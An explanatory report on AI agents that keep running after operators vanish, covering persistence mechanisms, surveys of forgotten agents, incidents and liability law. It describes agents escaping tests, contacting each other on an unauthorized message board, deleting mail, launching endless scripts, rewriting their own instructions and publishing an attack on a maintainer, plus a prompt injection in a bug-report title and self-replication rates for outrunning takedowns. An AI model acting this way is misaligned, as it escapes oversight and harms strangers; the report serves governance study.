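# Responsibility for autonomous AI agents that keep running after their operators disappear

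## How can an AI agent keep running after its operator is gone?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money, with little human direction. Its operator is the person or company that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. An agent usually also depends on a developer, the company that trained its model, and a host, the company or network that supplies its computing. One firm can hold several of these roles. An AI company that runs agents on its own model in its own data centers holds all three.

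An AI agent can keep running after its operator is gone because a program stops only when someone stops it or it runs out of something it needs, and the operator's bankruptcy or death does not by itself cause either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines an AI system built to earn enough to pay its own server costs. Years after its owner's death, the system causes harm, and a search for the responsible person finds nobody. Such a system is an orphaned agent, meaning that it can still act but no operator is left who can and will answer for it. An unmonitored agent is more ordinary. It still has an operator that a court could reach, but the operator no longer watches it.

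### What an agent needs to go on acting

An agent needs a model to work out its next step, computers to run on, credentials to get into other systems, and money to pay for it all. After its operator disappears, it loses these at different times and for different reasons.

Some models stay on machines that the developer or its partners control. The agent sends each request there over the internet, and the operator gets a bill. Access ends when the bill goes unpaid, the developer closes the account, or the developer withdraws the model. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page carries notices that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had become unavailable and, later, that it was back. Other models are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the model's trained numbers for anyone to download. An agent running on a downloaded copy needs nothing further from the developer,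 and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Operators often rent computing by the hour or the month. If the bills go unpaid, the host will eventually suspend the server and delete its data. An agent on a machine the operator owns runs until the power, the internet connection or the disk fails.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent into an email account, a code repository or a payment system. Some expire on a fixed date, but others stay valid until somebody revokes them, and the operator who would have done that is gone. A service that receives a valid key can't easily check whether the agent using it still has an operator.

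The agent pays for what it needs with a card on file, a prepaid balance or a cryptocurrency wallet. A bank cancels the card once it learns that the holder has died or the company has closed, which may be some time later. A prepaid balance runs down. A cryptocurrency wallet is controlled by whoever holds its secret key, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level. Money is often the first of the agent's needs to run out, since it pays for most of the others.

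### Three set-ups

The effect of losing an operator depends on how the operator built the agent. Suppose a small shop's agent reorders stock using an AI model, through the shop's paid account with the model's developer. If the shop fails, its card will soon stop working, and the developer will refuse the requests that the agent's program keeps sending. The developer can also intervene earlier, since it knows which account the requests come from and may have records of them. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from the use of its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. An agent like this should not last long unless somebody prepaid a large sum or the card keeps working.

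The same shop could have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on a rented server. The model's developer would then receive no regular payments that could alert it by stopping, and it would have no way to shut the agent down. Only the hosting company could do that, and it may know little about the customer beyond a name and a payment record. If the owner paid for a year in advance, the agent could keep running until the year ended.

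An agent on a blockchain with its own wallet also doesn't depend on a single host. A blockchain is a ledger copied across thousands of independent computers, and the programs stored on it, known as smart contracts, run as written even if their authors want to withdraw them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that live on such infrastructure. The paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but the infrastructure exists. The agent collects its earnings in its wallet and spends them on computing. Sealed hardware can generate the wallet's key and hold it so that not even the person who deployed the agent can extract it. Running out of money ends an agent on a rented server, but this agent only freezes and restarts as soon as anyone adds funds, even decades later. To show how hard it is to stop such an agent by force, Hu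 and Fangting cite The DAO, a rogue contract that took a contested change to an entire network to halt in 2016.

The blockchain agent still depends on other people for one thing, its large language model. The model is far too big to run on the ledger itself, so the agent has to buy the model's output from people who run it on other computers, and they can refuse to sell.

### How operators disappear

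When a company dissolves, its bank accounts close and its contracts end, so an agent that relied on them loses its money and then its computing power. An administrator may manage the company's remaining assets for a while, but the agent may not be on the list of those assets. Some operators have no such closing procedure. One example is a decentralized autonomous organization, a group whose members vote on how to run a shared fund on a blockchain. Hu and Fangting expect some of these organizations to end because their members stop participating, leaving the wallet in place.

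When an operator dies, the heirs may not know that the agent exists. A server rented under a username is easier to overlook than a house or a bank account, and subscriptions continue until someone cancels them. In one of the invented testimonies in Hu and Fangting's paper, a family has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but no address at which to serve them.

An agent can also keep running because its owner has lost the keys, even though the owner is alive and may badly want to stop it. If the owner loses the password to an ordinary hosting account, the host can reset it. Control of a blockchain wallet depends entirely on holding the key, so an owner who loses it can no longer intervene, but may still have to answer for the damage. The agent is therefore out of control before it is orphaned. It becomes orphaned only if nobody can trace the owner or the owner refuses to answer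 for it.

An agent can also go unmonitored while the firm that runs it is still in business. An employee sets up the agent and moves to another job, and nobody takes over watching it. This is the most ordinary case, but in one respect the hardest, because no missed payment will shut the agent down. The firm's card still works, so the host and the developer get their money on time and have no reason to look, and the agent can run for as long as the firm does. If the firm later fails, the agent becomes orphaned, and by then there may be no one left who remembers what it was for.

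In all of these cases, people stop checking the agent's behavior against its instructions and correcting it as soon as the operator is gone. Hu and Fangting observe that nothing on a blockchain marks the owner's death, so payments continue and the program keeps looping. Meanwhile, suppliers replace the underlying model, the agent's stored memory grows, and the markets and websites around it change. Hu and Fangting call the result a feral agent, by analogy with domestic animals gone wild. Their evidence for drift comes from Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves, and produce successor agents. Agents there came to differ in ideology through exposure to social media alone. Spore.fun is one unusual experiment, and an agent that only reorders printer paper has less room to drift.

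### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels by how much they can obtain of what they need without a person. The highest level is the self-sovereign agent, an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, with no continuing human involvement in its operation.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money that a sponsor supplies | Ending the process or revoking the credentials |
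| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, and earns enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its host or account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts further copies of itself that carry on its work | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single administrator acting alone |

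Even an agent low on this scale can keep running after its operator stops watching it. The forgotten agent in a solvent firm is at Level 1 and may run for years. Agents at the higher levels could keep running after the operator's money is gone too.

The threshold for Level 2 is a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

$R$ is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its expected average. $C_{\text{op}}$ is the operating cost over the same period. Qu and colleagues calculate it as the sum of what the agent spends on running the model, outside tools and services, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts and retries. The cost of failures is easy to overlook, but an agent that fails at half its jobs still pays for the work it did on them.

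Suppose an agent has $600 and costs $20 a day to run. With no income, it stops after 30 days. If it earns $15 a day, it lasts 120 days, and if it earns a steady $20, it can run indefinitely. When the daily cost $C$ exceeds the daily revenue $R$, a balance $B$ lasts $B/(C-R)$ days, which rises steeply as $R$ approaches $C$. Raising revenue from $15 to $19 a day, for example, extends the agent's run from 120 days to 600. An agent that earns less than it costs can therefore keep running long after its operator is gone.

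Breaking even on average isn't enough to keep an agent running for years, because real income is uneven. Suppose an agent spends $20 a day and earns $40 on some days and nothing on others, for an average of $20. Its balance will rise and fall with no upward trend, so it will eventually hit zero. To last for years, the agent needs a surplus and a reserve large enough to cover bad weeks.

Even a rich agent remains at Level 2 while one host can switch it off. Copying changes that. Qu and colleagues describe Level 3 as a race, which the agent wins when

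$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the rate at which new working copies start and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ the rate at which other people remove them. The difficulty for anyone trying to shut the agent down is mostly one of coordination. A single agent takes one decision by one host. Copies at a dozen hosts in several countries take a dozen decisions, by firms that know nothing of each other's customers, and one overlooked copy can be enough to start the process again.

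Every copy, however, has its own running costs, so an agent with no income runs out of money sooner if it copies itself. If the agent with $600 makes one copy and neither earns anything, the two spend $40 a day and the money is gone in 15 days. Qu and colleagues therefore have their agent reproduce only once it has saved enough to do so, which means its survival still depends mostly on meeting the break-even condition.

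Early copies of an AI agent would probably share a wallet with the person who launched them, or pay that person a cut of their earnings, since otherwise there is little profit in launching them. A shared wallet gives that person some control, because withdrawing the funds hinders the agents. If the copies have entirely separate wallets, the person loses that control, and there is probably no trail of payments leading back to anyone.

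### Can agents pay for themselves?

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, partly because agents struggle to earn a living. They cited a score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. That score is from 2025 and is badly out of date.

The test consists of 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2, announced on November 9 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and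 Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3%, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In little more than a year, the best agents' pass rate has risen from one project in forty to about two in five.

A rough calculation can show what pass rate an agent needs to break even. The Center for AI Safety capped AI spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and at $50 for the other models it tested in July. Scale Labs gives the average project's value as $632.60. Suppose an agent spends the full $150 on every attempt, receives the freelancer's price when its work passes, and receives nothing when it fails. It would then need to pass about 24% of projects to cover its costs. Fable 5 would have lost about $50 per attempt, while Fable 5.2, at the same cost, would gain about $111. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.3% of projects but would have roughly broken even because of its $50 cap, so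 a cheaper model can break even before a better one does. The median project, however, is worth only $200, and an agent spending $150 an attempt would need to pass 75% of such jobs to break even.

This calculation is probably too favorable to the agents. Clients may well pay less for a machine's work than for a person's, the projects that passed may mostly be the cheaper ones, and a freelancer who delivers unusable work three times out of five soon has no clients. In the agents' favor, many projects do not reach the cap, and Anthropic charges a fifth less per token (the unit of text by which it bills) for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. The largest omission is that Scale Labs left out projects that require direct contact with a client, so the index does not measure whether an agent could find work, agree on a price and get paid.

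Brand and Burnham (2026) raise a similar but broader doubt in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They argue that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI can do a whole job. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models scored 65% on average on tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

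Qu and colleagues note, however, that an agent can keep its server on by being profitable in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time, even if it would not make a good employee. They cite a LinkedIn post whose author reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or some $28 a day. They also cite one AI company's figure of about a dollar an hour for running an agent on its model, or $24 a day if it runs continuously. The evidence is weak because the earnings are self-reported, cover a single week and come from a different system than the cost figure. Still, the figures suggest that an agent needs to earn little to cover its running costs. Most existing blockchain agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty crypto tokens, and Qu and colleagues consider them fragile for that reason.

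It therefore seems feasible for an agent using the models of late 2026 to cover its costs for some months in a narrow trade. Nobody has yet shown an agent doing so for years without a person to step in when a website changes or a customer complains. The more immediate problem is an agent that earns nothing and runs on an account balance or payment card that someone left behind.

Governments have faced a similar problem with orphan wells, which are unplugged oil or gas wells with no known or solvent owner. Somebody still has to pay to seal the well and restore the land around it, and mines need similar work when they close. To avoid inheriting the bill, governments ask firms for financial assurance, which is money or a guarantee set aside in advance so that the work gets done even if the firm fails. Wells and AI agents are alike in that the operator earns income while they run, but the costs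 of shutting them down and of any damage can come due after the operator has gone. Firms have been abandoning wells and mines for long enough that there is a record of which remedies worked.

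## How common are agents that nobody watches, and what harm have they done?

Nobody has counted the agents whose operators have disappeared. The closest figures cover agents inside companies that still exist. The best of these come from a vendor, Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days.

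The 180-day figure is more reliable because Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, and some agents run only monthly or quarterly. An agent that prepares a quarterly report can look abandoned after 60 days even though it is working as intended, but it should not look abandoned after 180. The sample is also limited to Arrakis's own customers, who may have more agents than most firms or take better care of them.

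Even a perfect count of dormant agents would miss those that still run with nobody watching. An agent that hasn't run for six months is doing nothing, and the danger is that somebody restarts it while its credentials still work. An agent that runs every night but whose output nobody reads would show up as active in Arrakis's data. Nobody seems to have published a figure for such agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes good practice in computer security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% of their organizations had discovered AI agents they didn't know they had, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring an agent.

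The Cloud Security Alliance has no agent-security product to promote, but Token Security, which does, paid for one of the Alliance's surveys and helped write the questions. In that survey, 65% of organizations reported an agent-related incident. In another Alliance survey, commissioned by Zenity, nearly half reported an agent-related security incident. The size of the gap suggests that the result depends a good deal on who is asked and what counts as an incident. A third Alliance survey, of 228 professionals, found that 85% of organizations used agents in production, according to *More Than Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*. Help Net Security reported in *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) that responsibility for how those agents log in and what they can reach was fragmented.

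All three surveys count organizations, so a single unknown agent puts a firm of 10,000 people among the 82%. "Unknown" also means unknown to the security staff, and the colleague who built the agent may use it every day. The figure on retirement is more informative, because a company with no procedure for retiring agents will probably accumulate them as staff move on.

### Has an orphaned agent caused a large loss?

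No one has published a case of a large loss traced to an agent with no living operator. Hu and Fangting also treat the truly ownerless agent as a future development.

The record of harm may be incomplete, since an agent's operator is often the person who can explain what it did. If an orphaned agent drained an account, the victim's bank might well record it as ordinary fraud. In the Token survey, 35% reported financial losses from agent incidents, but the Alliance's summary gives no amounts and doesn't separate forgotten agents from those in daily use.

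In some of the best-known incidents, the operator was known and reacted quickly. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model act through a person's accounts and files. The agent began mass-deleting her email, and she had to run to the computer because she could not stop it from her phone (Krebs on Security, 2026). Pogorelec describes a larger case investigated by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a test found an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

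Neither case involves a missing operator, so neither counts as harm by an orphaned agent. But they do suggest that some incidents would be worse without an operator. If Yue had not intervened, the agent would presumably have kept deleting emails until the inbox was empty.

The other documented cases also had operators, but they were inattentive, anonymous or deliberately hands-off. These cases are the best available evidence of what an agent does when nobody corrects it.

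### Money spent

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of agents left running. In February 2026, the team gave OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and unrestricted access to the command line. The agents ran around the clock, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them.

One researcher asked an agent named Ash to write a timestamp into a file and watch whether the file went stale. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash listed problems including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left both scripts running. Another agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered. Its owner had to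 revise its instructions over several days to fix this.

The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) overstated its most striking figure, the length of a conversation between two agents that a researcher had told to reply to each other. It reported that the conversation lasted nine days or more and used about 60,000 tokens. The team has since checked the paper against the agents' logs and corrected the duration to about an hour, after which the agents ended their own scheduled jobs. Even the original 60,000 tokens would have cost a few dollars at most. The evidence for endless conversations between agents is therefore weak, but the correction doesn't affect the finding about endless background scripts.

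But Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely used the tools they had for acting on their own, and kept asking for instructions even after an owner told them to work autonomously. An agent like that would mostly stall if its operator disappeared. These agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, however, and newer models can work for much longer without help.

In a longer experiment, *OpenLife* (2026), researchers left a group of agents running for about 85 days. One agent compiled its essays into a short book, and a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside an assigned task. It would pay for five hours of running at the cost Qu and colleagues cite, a dollar an hour.

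Spore.fun, the experiment with self-funding agents, produced a much richer agent. Each agent must raise the total value of its token to $500,000 before it can produce offspring, and it self-destructs if it fails to do so within a set period, such as 14 days. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) counts 13 descendants over four generations. By May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. If it cost $20 a day to run, that balance would last more than 15 years, provided the crypto held its value. Most self-funding agents may therefore shut down early, while a rare successful one has enough money to run for a very long time.

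Spore.fun's agents were not orphaned, regardless of what their wallets held, because the developers kept a kill switch that could end any of them. The developers also intervened with new code when automated traders kept buying up the tokens of newly launched agents.

### Credentials open to thieves

A forgotten agent can be dangerous even when it isn't running. Arrakis found that people outside the company could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a request, without checking who sent it. If "dormant" here means idle for 60 days, that is about 19% of all the agents that were switched on. The sender doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already has its own credentials. In the whole sample, 19% of agents had keys or tokens that never expire written into their configurations, and 70%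 were connected to at least one service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, such as cloud storage.

These figures describe security weaknesses, and Pogorelec's report mentions no thefts that exploited them. The same caution applies to the counts of exposed OpenClaw agents. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester whom Krebs quotes, found hundreds of OpenClaw servers online whose settings pages would show a visitor every credential the agent used. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) cites a count by the firm SecurityScorecard of more than 41,000 exposed installations. Neither count shows how many owners were still watching their agents.

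Some people have had an agent on their computer without knowing it. In an attack that began in January 2026, a hacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. An AI agent that sorted such reports followed the instruction, and the hacker eventually got a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed the agent OpenClaw, with full access to the machine, on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

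A stranger can also get private data by asking for it. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher with no authority over the agent Ash claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The setup didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, and Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so their results don't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

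Better measurements exist for older software. Amazon's S3 service stores files in named containers called buckets. Once an owner deletes a bucket, anyone with an account can register the same name, and programs that still point to it will fetch whatever the new owner puts there. Starting in November 2024, the security company watchTowr looked for buckets that governments, large companies and major software projects had used and then abandoned. It found about 150 and registered them, spending a little over $400 on the whole project. The company reports in *8 Million Requests Later* that the buckets received more than 8 million requests over two months, an average of roughly 900 a day for each bucket.

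The requests came from the networks of NASA, military organizations, banks and Fortune 500 companies, among others. Many were for software updates or ready-to-run programs, so an attacker could have responded with malicious code. watchTowr only logged the requests, and Amazon later took over the buckets so that nobody else could claim them. watchTowr sells security services and chose buckets likely to have many users, so the 150 buckets are not a representative sample, though server logs are harder to dispute than survey answers.

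In this case the storage no longer had an owner, and nobody had noticed that running programs were still requesting files from an address that no longer existed. An AI agent that loads tools or instructions from an address its operator no longer controls would have the same weakness. It may be easier to hijack than an ordinary program, since plain text can be enough to change what it does.

### Harm to strangers

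The best-documented harm to an outsider is a blog post in which an OpenClaw agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The agent, whose account name was crabby-rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib on February 9, 2026. Shambaugh closed the proposal two days later because matplotlib doesn't accept contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then researched him and published the post, which named him and accused him of insecurity and of guarding his territory.

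Nobody tracked down the operator, who came forward anonymously about six days later, according to Shambaugh's blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the agent a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it before it was published. The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

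This account can't be verified, and Shambaugh doesn't fully trust it. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The speed of the work supports the first explanation, since the agent proposed the code, attacked Shambaugh and apologized within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity.

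The agent ran for six days after the attack, and the operator hasn't explained why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account then went quiet. The agent was never orphaned, since its operator could still stop it, but for most of a week Shambaugh had no one to contact, much like the victim of an orphaned agent. The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page still lists the operator as unidentified.

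The same agent had also proposed a change to SymPy, a mathematics library whose rules were written on the assumption that a person was behind every contribution. A message on the project's mailing list said, "In the agent case no human will be held accountable."

Spore.fun may have cost more people money, but the evidence is weaker. Its agents sold tokens to real buyers in a market full of speculation and automated traders. Hu and Rong infer that some buyers lost money but give no total.

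### Drift from the original purpose

Adam and Eve, two of the Spore.fun agents whose views diverged, had identical code. After they had run separately for about two weeks, a developer proposed letting the public contribute traits to their offspring. Adam's posts rejected the idea, while Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different stored memories and to chance in the model's output, and they find no sign of intent. Outsiders could also steer an agent. They repeated an insult so many times that it entered the agent's memory, and the agent began to repeat it.

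Drift need not be harmful. The OpenLife agents ran websites and produced essays, animations and more than a thousand pieces of music that nobody had assigned. This may be the point of the experiment for an operator who is paying the bill and reading the results, but after the operator has gone, the agents are spending money for no purpose.

OpenClaw agents can drift more directly, because they can edit their own instruction files. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), by the *Agents of Chaos* team, counts 707 file edits by three agents in 22 days, including 71 to long-term memory files. A stranger can also cause such edits. One researcher used the display name of the agent Ash's owner, opened a new private channel, and got Ash to delete its memory and instructions and hand over administrative access.

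Similar edits may have led to the attack on Shambaugh. The crabby-rathbun agent's instruction file included directions to have strong opinions and not to back down, along with an invitation to revise the file as it learned. The operator doesn't know when the line about not backing down appeared, so it is unclear whether the operator or the agent wrote it.

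## Who is legally answerable when the operator no longer exists?

Courts do not treat an AI agent as a legal person, so anyone harmed by an agent whose operator is gone has to find a person or company to sue. Qu and colleagues note that these claims usually target whoever developed, deployed or operated the software. The law is unsettled even when those parties are easy to find. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems. Stan reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) that nobody could yet say who was liable.

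Suppose a small US company runs an agent that checks competitors' prices, using an open-weight model on a rented server. The company dissolves, but it has paid for the server a year in advance and nobody turns the agent off. Months later, the agent starts a script with no stopping condition, similar to those in the *Agents of Chaos* study. The script requests pages from a stranger's online shop so often that the shop goes down for a week, and its owner loses $40,000 in sales.

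### The dissolved company and the people behind it

The shopkeeper starts with the company that operated the agent. She has to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. Leaving an agent running with nobody watching it is fairly good evidence of carelessness. Proving her claim may be easier than collecting damages, because the company paid out its remaining money when it closed.

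Many US states let people sue a dissolved company for a limited time. In Delaware, where many companies are registered, they generally have three years. This period usually starts when the company dissolves, not when the harm happens, so someone harmed by its agent in the fourth year may be too late to sue.

If the company gave its last money to its shareholders, the claimant can generally recover from each shareholder up to the amount they received. Limited liability protects them beyond that amount unless the claimant shows that they treated the company as an extension of themselves, for example by mixing its money with their own, and that protecting them would be unjust. Courts rarely set limited liability aside merely because a company had too little money.

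Directors answer for their own wrongdoing. A claimant would need evidence that, when the company closed, a particular director knew the agent was still running or carelessly failed to check. If everyone had forgotten about the agent, she will struggle to show that any one director was responsible for it, and her claim against the directors will probably fail.

If the operator was instead a person trading without a company, they had no limited liability, and a claim can go to their estate after death. But estates also have deadlines for creditors, and the heirs may already have spent the money.

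### The developer, the host and the insurer

The model's developer has more money, but the shopkeeper would have to prove more to win against it. According to Lawfare, a developer under the ordinary negligence standard is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts treat a breach of a relevant safety law, or a departure from the industry's usual safety practices, as strong evidence of such a failure. She might show that the developer knew its model tended to start endless scripts and released it anyway. The developer would reply that the operator chose the agent's permissions and then abandoned it.

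She could instead argue that the model is a defective product, and then she would not have to prove carelessness. US courts are unsure whether AI models are products, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability case brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide, but that ruling only let the case continue.

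The shopkeeper's claim against the developer is most likely to fail because she has only lost sales, and her computers still work. In both negligence and product liability, US courts generally restrict claims for money lost without injury or damage to property.

The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. Such a contract doesn't bind someone who never signed it and is harmed by the agent, though it may let the developer recover from the operator whatever it has to pay that person. Once the operator has dissolved, a developer that loses in court has to pay without being reimbursed.

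The host can still stop the agent, but it rents out computers and normally has no duty to examine what its customers run on them. The shop owner's case gets much stronger once she tells the host that one of its servers is bringing down her shop. If she writes on the third day and the host waits a day before acting, she may have a claim for that day's sales, or about $5,700 of the $40,000, but the earlier losses came before the host knew about the problem.

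Her remaining option is her own insurer, and she only has to show that her policy covers the loss. Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually requires physical damage, so she would probably need a separate cyber policy. Without coverage, she bears most of the loss herself. An insurer that pays her can normally take over her legal claims and sue the same companies, but it will face the same obstacles.

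### Why agency law fits AI agents badly

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, and it is the reason an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistakes. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains why this law is poorly suited to making operators answer for their AI agents. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, borrows ideas from agency law but does not argue that courts should apply it directly. One reason is that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, requires both parties in an agency relationship to be legal persons.

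Employers influence human agents through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt argues that all of these work less well on software. Money and reputation don't necessarily motivate an AI agent, and it often causes harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty, the classic worry about human agents. It may act too quickly for anyone to supervise. An orphaned agent also has no employer left to dismiss it.

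The Restatement makes a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, liable for harmful acts within the agent's actual authority. But a human agent's authority can end when the agent should realize that the principal would no longer want the work done. If a company closes and its AI agent keeps checking prices when a human researcher would have stopped, the company's former owners could argue that the agent no longer had any authority to act.

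A separate rule makes principals liable for their own negligence in choosing, supervising or controlling an agent. This rule suits an abandoned agent better, but it covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit is appropriate for agents whose behavior is so hard to predict. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. Anyone could have foreseen that an unwatched agent with internet access might eventually overload somebody's website, even if nobody could have foreseen that this agent would bring down this shop's site.

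Agency law can also reward neglect. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that if liability depends on how much control operators exercise, they can avoid liability by exercising less control. An operator that abandons its agent no longer exercises any control over it.

Kolt instead proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A court would consider what each company knew about the agent (such as safety test results), whether the company could change the agent's design or operation, and how much money and technical skill the company had.

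In the shopkeeper's case, the operator was best placed to prevent the harm but has no money. The developer has money and could have tested the model more thoroughly, but it can't stop a copy somebody has already downloaded. The host also has money and can stop the agent, but only after it learns of the problem. Kolt's test would give the shopkeeper a better chance against the developer and the host than she has now.

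Kolt doesn't say how to weigh the two criteria when they point to different companies, which will usually happen when the operator no longer exists. The test might also encourage companies to run agents through firms with few assets, which would then bear less of the liability. Kolt sees a similar danger in holding specialized agents to a higher standard of care. Rich developers might stop building them and leave the work to poorer companies whose agents are less safe.

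### The European Union's rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which would normally cover an agent that a company launched in 2025 and then forgot.

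The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles whether software is a product, a question that troubles US courts. Its recitals, which explain how to read the articles, classify software as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system as a manufacturer.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. When technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant can then rebut the presumption. Once a claim is plausible, the defendant must also disclose relevant evidence, but disclosure doesn't help much if the logs disappeared with the operator.

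Even so, the shopkeeper would get nothing. The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- loss of data that the owner did not use for work

The recitals rule out claims for purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, contrasting their liability for harm to people with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its agent causes. But if an agent whose operator had disappeared wiped a stranger's only copy of her family photographs, she could claim for any resulting financial loss, including the cost of recovering them.

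A claimant would still have to find someone to pay. Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a company that develops an agent for its own use is a manufacturer, but in this case it no longer exists. The developer of the model may be liable as the maker of a defective component. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, only that company is liable for the software's defects, and in the case of an orphaned agent, that company has disappeared. Courts will probably have to decide whether an AI company's free release of a model counts as commercial activity.

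Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a developer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, and the product is still within its control. According to the recitals, that control lasts as long as the developer can supply updates. This clearly covers a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a corrected version, but nobody at the dissolved operator will install it, and the directive doesn't address that situation.

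If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, other companies can be liable, starting with the importer. A distributor becomes liable if the victim asks it to identify either a responsible company in the Union or its own supplier, and it doesn't do so within a month. These rules help with anonymous or foreign sellers, but not with an agent that a company built for itself and never sold.

When liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist, Article 8(5) allows member states to use existing compensation schemes for particular sectors or set up new ones, preferably without public money. It doesn't require them to, and the directive itself creates no fund. The right to compensation also generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, unless the victim has already gone to court. An agent that can keep paying its own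 bills could outlast the ten-year limit.

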